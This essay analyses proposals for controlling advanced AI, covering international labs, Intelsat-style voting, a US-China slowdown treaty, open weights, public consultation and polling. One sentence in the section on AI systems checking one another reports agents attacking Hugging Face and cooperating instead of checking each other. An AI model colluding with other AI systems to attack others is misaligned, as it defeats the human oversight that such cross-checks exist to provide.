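*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a laboratory shared by member states be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) outside the laboratory and require cloud providers to prevent them. Later, they would track AI chips and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

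The threshold would have to fall over time because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to about 10²¹ within ten years to block the same models. The ban would then cover many more organisations and be harder to enforce.

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove that they were safe before building anything stronger. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its researchers would accept background checks, strict secrecy and a ban on similar work after they left. All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries.

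The proposal is much less specific about who would be in charge. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion the project, and they want every country to be able to join, but they don't say how votes would be divided. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, says it would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. That seems optimistic. For security, Hausenloy and colleagues consider having many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up the right to train advanced AI and be unable to see what the laboratory was doing.

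They also accept that one laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many would, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They don't address whether governments would agree to any of this, but imagine that it could start with national bans in the United States and a few other countries.

### Intelsat

The United States could have built a global satellite network alone in the early 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US chose to have partners largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries. Members invested money and received a return, and a US company, COMSAT, managed the system.

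Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was likely to use the network. The United States began with 60.1%, and the agreement guaranteed that it would never have less than 50.5%. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. On some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The United States could then go ahead without Europe if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

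Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the US vote at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat. Forethought takes this as proof that states can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. The case also shows that a dominant state may accept limits on its vote, at least when it expects its lead to shrink anyway.

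### How votes turn into power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its power. Suppose a body has four members with 52, 16, 16 and 16 votes. If a decision needs 51 votes, the first member can decide everything alone, and the other three have no power even though they hold 48% of the votes.

The Banzhaf index measures this more generally. It counts how often each member is decisive across every combination of members that could pass a proposal. A member is decisive if the proposal would fail without its votes, and its index is its share of all decisive cases.

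If a decision needs 67 votes, the first member needs at least one partner, and seven combinations can pass a measure. The first member is decisive in all seven. Each partner is decisive only once, when it is the first member's sole supporter. The first member therefore has seven of the ten decisive votes.

| Votes needed | Who must agree | First member's index | Each partner's index |
|---|---|---|---|
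| 51 | The first member | 100% | 0% |
| 67 | The first member and any one partner | 70% | 10% |
| 80 | The first member and any two partners | 40% | 20% |
| 85 | All four | 25% | 25% |

The same four members with the same votes can therefore have anything from singular control to fully joint control, depending on how many votes the treaty requires for a decision. The index also treats every combination as equally likely, but in real alliances some combinations are more likely than others. If one partner relied on the first member for its defence and always voted with it, the first member could decide alone even when a decision needed 67 votes.

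### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most specific voting rules of these proposals, though its author calls it a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. A coalition of democracies would fund one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

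The United States would get 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15%. All countries that followed the rules would share another 10%. The project would gradually sell the remaining 23% to later members and to companies, which would get no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. It would need other states' support for major decisions, such as which company gets the contract, what values the AI has, when to deploy a model, and whether to publish its parameters. These would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

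The requirement that six founders agree may matter much more than the two-thirds vote. Before any country bought part of the unsold 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 shares owned by countries. If only those 77 shares counted, it would have 67.5% of the vote, just over two-thirds. The draft treaty attached to the proposal includes the two-thirds vote but not the founders' separate agreement. If governments signed that version and counted votes this way, the United States could make even the major decisions alone.

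Votes won't restrain a state that can seize the project. Forethought therefore wants only half of the data centres to be in the United States, and wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's parameters and divide them among the founding countries, six of which would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

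The switches create a version of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose any of the nine founders can shut the project down alone, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so by mistake in a given year. The chance of at least one mistaken shutdown a year would then be 37%. If two founders had to act together, the risk would fall to about 7%, but a single founder who spotted a real coup would need to persuade another founder.

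Members would need the project's approval to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations outside it. Countries that kept to this limit could buy access to the project's models, even if they didn't join. They would also receive a share of its profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States has no obvious reason to share control. The other founders would contribute money, researchers and secure supplies of chips, and they could threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines that the United States needs. That gives them more leverage than Intelsat's other members had, since the United States did not need those members' technology to build satellites. The founders would probably have to use this leverage before the United States had enough chips to build advanced AI alone.

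### A treaty on pace

The other approach leaves AI development with companies and countries but limits it everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a treaty to prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would also require each member to ban work that materially advances toward superintelligence, because nobody knows which step would produce it. Members would have to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent such work in countries outside the treaty.

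In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, proposed slowing that development without stopping it. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China and would delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario described in the project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, and co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that policymakers might well not listen.

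Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how it would work:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones.
2. They move almost all of the chips to licensed data centres, which each side may inspect.
3. Existing companies keep training and selling models there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time.
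4. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and spend years using it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
5. Around 2040, if they are very confident in the AI by then, they give it the final say over a few critical matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons.

The plan depends on China wanting a deal. Its supporters argue that China is behind, so an enforced tie with the US would suit it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, questions whether China will see it this way. It estimates that the US leads in AI models by perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in other areas, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity. A rising country may not think it needs such an intrusive agreement to avoid defeat.

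The same critique's more basic objection is that the plan does not say how the two governments would settle a disagreement. In one part of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to ban it if the United States does too. If they hadn't agreed, either country could have destroyed the other's AI chips, but it would have lost its own.

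Nuclear deterrence rests on a similar threat, but radar can show whether someone has launched a missile. There may be no equally clear sign of a dangerous training run, so states might have to rely on a panel of experts who disagree. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure, but still thinks open research with improvised bargaining is much better than the present situation.

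It's difficult to think of a voting rule that both the United States and China would accept. With one vote each, either can block the other, and every dispute ends in bargaining. A third voter could break the tie, but then either country could be outvoted on its own security. The easiest solution might be to decide in advance what happens when they disagree. For example, any limit they had set on AI could stay in place until both agreed to raise it.

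### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt at joint control of a dangerous technology came in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. A group of American officials and advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors could not safely police rival national programmes, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous nuclear plants itself.

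The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

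That vote helps to explain the Soviet objection. In a body dominated by friends of the United States, the Soviet Union would have had a vote but little power. It would also have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its secret bomb programme while the United States still had a working arsenal. American leaders did not trust the Soviet Union enough to disarm first, and many historians doubt that either government wanted an agreement on terms the other could accept.

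The AI Futures Project's plan handles the order of concessions better, because both countries would open their data centres and accept the same ceiling at once. MAGIC is closer to the Baruch Plan, because an international body would own the dangerous facilities and all others would be banned. It would face the same argument about who stops first.

### A coalition of democracies or a deal with China

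The coalition Amodei proposed in June 2026 would begin with countries that already trust each other. Its members would share chips and AI's economic benefits, coordinate safety rules, and defend each other against attacks that use AI. He wants membership to become more attractive and exclusion more damaging over time, so that less democratic countries eventually accept the coalition's standards to join. Ideally, the coalition would come to include every country.

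The coalition would pool very few decision rights, but it could still have a lot of power over outsiders because it would restrict their supply of chips. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes this as Cold War logic. If Chinese leaders believed the comparison, they would have good reason to treat the coalition as a military threat, even if its members considered it defensive.

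China's government objected to such arrangements before Amodei proposed this one. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation instead. Both positions serve China's interest in buying foreign chips, much as export controls help American companies that compete with Chinese ones.

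After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

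An incident channel could be very useful if a swarm of AI agents from one country attacked systems in the other, because the second government might otherwise assume the attack was deliberate. But neither a channel nor a dialogue lets one government delay the other's training runs, so each still controls AI separately. The coalition and the dialogue could also conflict if governments deny China chips through one while asking for its trust in the other.

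### Countries without a vote

Almost all of these designs give most countries little say. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven countries were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred were party to none. At a UN summit that year, there was no support for an ambitious new institution and no money for one.

The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposed project have about 9% of the world's population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's population, would receive roughly 0.9% of the shares from the portion reserved for all countries, although it could buy more. The eight smaller founders would receive almost 1.9% each on average. Forethought admits this is unrepresentative and unjust, but argues that it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. In the AI Futures Project's plan,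 countries other than the United States and China would be what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth.

A small group can agree faster. Intelsat's founders took two years to get from the US law to a signed agreement, partly because the United States kept the negotiations away from the UN. A body that gave every country one vote would be more representative, but the countries that make chips and train models might not join it. One compromise would be to let a small group make urgent decisions to stop a model and give every country a vote on how to share the benefits. Delay would do less harm in decisions about benefits, and countries outside the small group have at least as much at stake in them as its members do.

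### Hidden chips and private messages

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because large data centres use enormous amounts of electricity and manufacturers keep sales records. If a country had 10 million AI chips, the untraced 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for a serious secret project. The plan therefore relies on such a project being slow, and Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

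The estimate is uncertain, and it gets worse with time because better algorithms would let a secret project do more with the same 150,000 chips. This is one reason the plan doesn't delay superintelligence forever. Arms control agreements also tend to break down. The main US-Russian nuclear treaty expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran worked for barely two years.

Inspection could also threaten ordinary people's privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan would give governments physical access to almost everything people ask AI to do. The plan guarantees that companies won't store users' requests, but this guarantee covers only computing equal to 100,000 H100s, a common AI chip. The plan allows up to 100 billion H100s' worth of computing without any such protection. At those limits, only about one-millionth of the world's AI computing would have the full guarantee.

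Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this comparison because the rules exist to let both countries know where the chips are. That is a good answer for the chip registry, which doesn't reveal what people type, just as a car registration doesn't reveal where they drive. It's a weaker answer for equipment that can read the data inside a data centre. The author who replied to the critique said the plan would still work if use were much more private. If so, the two governments should write the stronger privacy protection into the treaty, since neither would have much reason to add it later.

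### Leaving a bad world authority

If a single international body controlled all advanced AI and became corrupt or oppressive, people would have no alternative to it, whereas customers can leave a bad company and people can sometimes flee a bad government. The body's members might also find it easier to agree to exclude everyone else from power than to restrain one another.

Intelsat's members built alternatives to it, with national satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and competition eventually contributed to its privatisation in 2001. A project with a monopoly on AGI would exist to prevent such competition. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) include among the possible outcomes that competitors soon catch up with whoever builds AGI first and governments cope without much difficulty. A bad authority might not last in that case,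 but if nobody can catch up, its original rules could matter for a very long time.

Forethought's draft treaty would expire so that its terms don't become permanent. Members would have to negotiate a new agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat did something similar, but its smaller members could expect to be in a stronger position when they renegotiated. Five years after AGI, the United States might be so far ahead that its partners had nothing left to bargain with. An earlier deadline, such as a fixed date before the project is expected to reach AGI, would protect them better.

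An AI treaty would do little to reassure a country's rivals if that country could leave and immediately start a forbidden training run. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons lets a country withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty could help prevent this problem by setting a notice period longer than the training run would take, as long as inspectors stayed in the data centres until the period ended.

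The danger also depends on which rights the authority holds. A body allowed only to stop training runs could be overcautious or corrupt, and it could protect its members' existing models from competition. But it would have no superintelligence it could use to make the rest of the world obey. A body that builds and owns the only superintelligence could use it that way, so its members would need a way to restrain the body that still worked if its managers refused to cooperate.

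## Can the public hold control through access or through a vote?

A world body for AI would answer to governments, so most people could influence it only through their own governments. The public might also hold control more directly. A promise to put AI in the public's hands can mean either that everyone will be able to use it or that everyone will have a say in decisions about it.

Cars illustrate the difference between access and a vote. An adult with enough money can buy a car and drive it wherever they like, but this doesn't let them decide how fast other people may drive past a school. They need a vote for that, which people who can't afford a car also have.

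### What users and voters can decide

People can use advanced AI through a paid service or by running an open-weight model. The table compares the decision rights each would give them with those they would gain from a vote that companies had to obey.

| Decision right | Paid service | Open-weight model | Binding vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to train a more capable model, and how fast | None | Further training of the downloaded model only | A share in setting the pace for every developer |
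| Who holds the parameters | None | A copy that the developer can't take back | A share in deciding who may hold or publish them |
| The model's values and limits | Whatever settings the provider offers | Freedom to change them, including by removing safeguards | A share in setting limits for everyone |
| Who may use it, and for what | Own use, on the provider's terms | Own use, and usually freedom to pass the model on | A share in the rules for all users |
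| Who gets the gains | What the user earns or saves with it, minus the fee | The same, minus the cost of computing | A share in decisions about taxes and public payments |
| Who can stop it | Own use only | Own copy only | A share in the power to halt training or close a service, but not to erase downloaded copies |

Running an open-weight model gives a person a lot of control over their own use of AI, but even a million people with their own copies can't stop a company from training its next model. Voting gives people joint control over everybody's use of AI under majority rule, though each voter's share of that control is tiny.

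Access also handles disagreement better than a vote does when a choice mostly affects the user, but worse when the choice endangers others. Suppose 60% of people want an AI tutor to be strict and 40% want it to be gentle. Access lets everyone choose, whereas a vote would force the majority's taste on the rest. Now suppose 60% want to ban models that can help design a virus. Letting everyone choose won't work, because one user could harm people who chose differently.

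### Meta's case for access

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argues for access in the company's manifesto *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He says people disagree about what makes a good life, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone. He would rather give every person an agent that pursues that person's goals. People and institutions with such agents would then keep one another in check, as competing interests do in a democracy.

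In one of his examples, the only person with a superintelligent lawyer could win a lawsuit even when they were in the wrong, but courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had such a lawyer. He thinks the same is true of hacking, because a skill that would let one person break into almost any system would help everyone else secure theirs.

Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to auction additional computing. It also promises a private mode in which even Meta can't read what people tell their agents. That would be a big change, because Meta can currently train its systems on nearly every conversation people have with its assistant, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*.

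The auction is a weak point in the plan. Zuckerberg says it would direct computing to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but people's bids depend on their wealth as well as their needs. At the same price, a company that spends $1 million a month gets 100,000 times as much computing as a person who spends $10. Equal access to a superintelligent lawyer therefore wouldn't mean equal help in court, and Amodei's proposed right to equally capable AI has the same problem.

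Zuckerberg doesn't want power to be equal everywhere, either. He wants those defending against criminals and terrorists to have more computing power and sometimes better models, and he would give the government early copies of models that companies are still training. This is sensible against terrorists, but the public would then need a way to restrain the defenders. Its own weaker agents might not be enough, so courts and elections would still matter a great deal.

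The manifesto also describes how access could fail completely. Zuckerberg writes that an AI system able to improve itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. With that advantage, a system running on 1% of the world's computing would slightly outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that companies devote a large majority of their computing to people's own goals. But if people had 80% and the self-improving system had 20%, the system would still outweigh them by 25 to 1. His proposal works only if everyone else gets the improvements almost immediately, or if somebody can stop the system.

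Zuckerberg says he shouldn't decide alone how Meta deploys superintelligence. The company's board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is a concession, but he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, and a founder with most of the votes can normally replace the directors. Meta's users get no vote on the criteria or the directors.

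### The open-weights letter

Meta had already signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July that asked US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI soon joined, even though both mostly offer closed models, but Anthropic did not. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 supporting organisations (EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026)).

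The signatories argue that open weights let customers keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. Outside researchers can also find flaws that a closed developer might miss or hide. The signatories concede that a developer can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They think a ban would be worse, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models that are about as good.

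The July attack on Hugging Face supports their case. The company first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack very quickly, Hugging Face's head of machine learning said in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Closed providers could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, but defenders would have to apply before an attack.

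Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia can sell more chips if many small developers build AI than if a few laboratories do. It adds that chip controls and compulsory testing, which Anthropic's chief executive prefers, would favour companies that already have plenty of computing power. The editorial still supports open weights, partly because they stop one government from switching off another country's AI overnight.

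### Many AIs checking one another

*Plural AI* (Naam, 2026) argues more generally for spreading AI widely. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist born in Egypt under a dictatorship, thinks concentrated power is a greater danger than misuse. He compares AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons, and recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI wanted full control of the presses because they could spread evil books as well as good ones. Naam prefers competition between several closed developers to a monopoly, and thinks open-weight models further reduce the danger of monopoly. He wants developers to use each other's AI systems to check their own.

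Such checks work only if the systems have different faults, just as requiring four companies to agree helped only when they decided independently. The open-weights letter defends distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation makes good models cheaper, but a distilled model may also learn the original's mistakes. If most models were distilled from the same two or three, they would be less useful as checks on each other. AI systems may also cooperate instead of checking one another, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

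Naam accepts that a world with many AIs will have accidents and malicious use. He expects break-ins to increase in the near term, because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do, but thinks defence will eventually have the advantage in software. Whether that advantage is enough depends a lot on how much damage one successful attack can do. If 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, and defenders have an independent 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt, there is still a 63% chance that at least one succeeds in a given year. Society can tolerate that risk if the result is a stolen database, but not if it is a pandemic.

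On biological weapons, Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. He would control the physical materials and speed up the development of cures. If harmful examples appeared, he would change the strategy. Waiting for such examples would be reasonable for a paid service, since its provider can add a safeguard the same day. But Meta and the other signatories admit that the developer of an open-weight model cannot control copies that people have downloaded.

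Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. In an earlier essay, he puts the burden of proof on those who want tight control and asks them for extremely strong evidence instead of hypothetical cases. I would not expect many people to dismiss this demand, given how much harm governments with too much power have done. But the most convincing evidence that a model is too dangerous to publish might be a disaster that happens after somebody publishes it.

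### What access depends on

The provider of a closed model can withdraw it, or a government can make the provider do so, as happened to Fable 5 in June 2026. Businesses built on the model had no right to keep using it. Open weights remove this risk for models people have already downloaded, but a developer does not have to publish the next one.

People also need hardware to run a model. News Anyway reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A laptop with 16 gigabytes could hold about 1% of the model. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters at a time, which saves a lot of computation, but running it at full speed normally requires keeping all 2.8 trillion in memory.

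Most people would have to rent computing from a cloud company to run a large open-weight model, and that company could cut them off, just as the developer of a closed model could. They would still be better off than customers of a closed model, because several cloud companies can run the same open-weight model and compete on price. Smaller models can run on a laptop but are somewhat less capable.

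Open-weight models have also tended to lag behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap may have changed since then. Formosa Deportiva reported that Kimi K3 beat leading American models on some benchmarks, though a model can do that without matching them overall.

A three-month lag matters more when AI improves quickly. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, a model three months behind could manage tasks only about 59% as long. Zuckerberg himself calls a two-month lead incredibly valuable. The comparison also covers only released models, and a developer may use a better one internally.

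### Asking the public how AI should behave

Some AI companies have asked the public for input on their models. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public draft principles for a language model. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 each. The researchers merged similar statements, dropped those without broad support, and trained a small model on the rest.

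Only about half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. In tests, the model trained on the public's principles was about as good at mathematics and language as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias across nine social categories. The experiment is good evidence that a company can train a usable model on principles the public helped to write.

However, the exercise gave the public little control. Anthropic chose the question and did not have to act on the answer. It kept its own principles for its commercial models, though it later added one from the exercise, about respect for disability rights.

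OpenAI did something similar in *Collective alignment* (2025). It asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank different answers to questions on contested subjects and to explain their rankings. It then compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised it on some points where they didn't. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

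People can give more considered answers if they first have time to learn about a subject. In 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, to hold a forum on AI agents. In the lab's usual method, participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question experts and then answer the same survey again. The organisers and companies chose the subject, and the companies could ignore the participants' advice.

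Surveying more people doesn't give the public more control over AI. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, which the polling firm YouGov conducted online in November and December 2025 (The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*). A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than half a percentage point. In the survey, 64% feared that AI would cause job losses, and 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes. Anthropic did not promise to train or release models differently as a result.

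Anthropic's Polis exercise and OpenAI's rankings concerned only the values and limits built into a model. Neither company asked participants whether it should train a more capable model, who should get the profits, or who should be able to stop it.

A citizens' assembly can have more influence when a legislature sets the question. Ireland's parliament asked 99 randomly selected citizens, chaired by a judge, to consider the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly could only advise, but it recommended replacing the ban, and Irish voters did so in a binding referendum in 2018. A legislature could ask citizens where to set OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence in the same way, which would give some substance to the company's pledge of democratic processes. The result would still bind only developers in that country.

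### Whom people want to be in charge

Surveys give the public even less control than an assembly does, but they can show whether people would accept a particular holder of control. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked about this most directly, in a survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults conducted through RAND in March and April 2025. It asked respondents who they would "trust most to manage and operate" AI systems as the systems become more capable. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above.

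"None of the above" was the most popular answer. More than half of those who chose another option preferred one of the two partnerships, even though 72% of the whole sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people may have meant that they distrusted every candidate. The list also had no option for citizens themselves, such as an elected council or an assembly, so the survey can't show how many people would have preferred that.

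Newer polls suggest that people's answers depend heavily on whether they can choose more than one body. In December 2025, 28% of American voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Five months later, Fox asked how much responsibility different bodies should have, and 54% said the industry should have a great deal, while 51% said the same of the federal government (Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). Opinion might have shifted, but the change in the question explains most of the difference.

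Americans also seem happy to let companies and the government limit each other. In a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults, respondents tended to think that both should manage AI and that companies would not do so responsibly alone (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, most of the 1,976 adults in another survey said they would let technology companies set limits on AI (ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026)).

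Support for international control weakens when people consider what their country would give up. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 83% of Americans favoured slowing the development of AGI until people understand its risks better. When they were asked about international coordination, they split roughly evenly, and support fell again when they were told that the US would give up some control over its own decisions. This matters for any treaty on the pace of AI development, because such a treaty requires countries to give up some control.

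Almost all of these polls covered only Americans. In a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, however, majorities in each wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom (Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026)).

The most recent poll, from October 2026, found that about 8 in 10 American adults think it is very or extremely important for their government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). People who agree on this may still disagree about which humans should have that control, since it could be held by a dictator, a company founder or a world parliament.

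### How much public support is enough?

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, would give public opinion something like a veto. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

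The statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in. The closest thing to a measure is a poll that the institute released with it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October. The pollsters classified 64% as "not bought in" on superhuman AI, 16% as "bought in" and 16% as ambiguous. People counted as bought in if they wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

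Of the first group's 64 percentage points, 30 were people who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 were people who would allow it once developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. If scientists agreed that it was safe, as the statement's first condition requires, the second condition might become much easier to meet. If everyone in the latter group switched to support, total support would reach 50%, or 66% if the ambiguous group switched too. A vote could then pass under a bare-majority rule but would narrowly fail under a two-thirds rule.

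The result would also depend on how pollsters asked the question. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found support for AI oversight ranging from 59% to 78% depending on the framing. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, overstated the result of the institute's poll. He said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, according to Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The poll found that 5% supported fast, unregulated development, but some of the remaining 95% were undecided or wanted something in between.

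A usable rule would need to specify a question, a threshold, who runs the poll and which countries it covers. It should also state what happens if people change their minds, since a country that had already built superintelligence might find it hard to go back. Americans in the same poll ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above the companies that build advanced AI when asked who should determine whether and how to develop it. None of these bodies is as directly accountable to the public as a parliament.

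### Bargaining over data

The public might also gain some control by supplying AI companies with data. Developers train models on what people write, record and discover, so people could refuse to supply more except on agreed terms. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that people negotiate those terms together, much as workers do through a union.

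The argument begins with the low cost of copying information, which lets competition drive its price towards zero. The people who produce it then earn little, while large companies that can collect and process it capture most of its value. AI makes this worse because it can extract useful knowledge from huge amounts of text very cheaply. Vincent and colleagues fear that people will eventually stop producing good information for public use, or will keep it secret.

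One publisher acting alone has almost no leverage over an AI developer. Suppose 1,000 publishers each supply 0.1% of the new text that a developer needs. The developer will hardly notice if one refuses, but if 600 refuse together, it loses 60% of that text and has a good reason to negotiate.

Journalists, researchers, artists or ordinary users would each authorise a trusted organisation to bargain for them. The organisation could ask for payment, reports on how the company uses their data, or limits on what the resulting models may do. Unlike a consultation, the contract would legally bind the company.

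To make this work, producers would have to stop companies from getting the same information elsewhere. They would also need some protection from antitrust law, because sellers who agree on terms can look like a cartel, just as AI companies do when they agree to slow down. Vincent and colleagues ask competition authorities to clarify that such groups are legal. They argue that regulation alone is too slow and too exposed to the companies' political influence, and that open-weight models won't spread power enough if closed models stay ahead or only people with capital can profit from open ones.

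Data bargaining has less influence over existing models, because their developers already have the data they trained on. A developer may also find substitutes, such as text that its own models generate. Data bargaining also doesn't give everyone an equal say. A scientific publisher whose articles no one else can supply might win large concessions, while a person who rarely writes online has almost nothing to withhold, even if they lose their job to AI.

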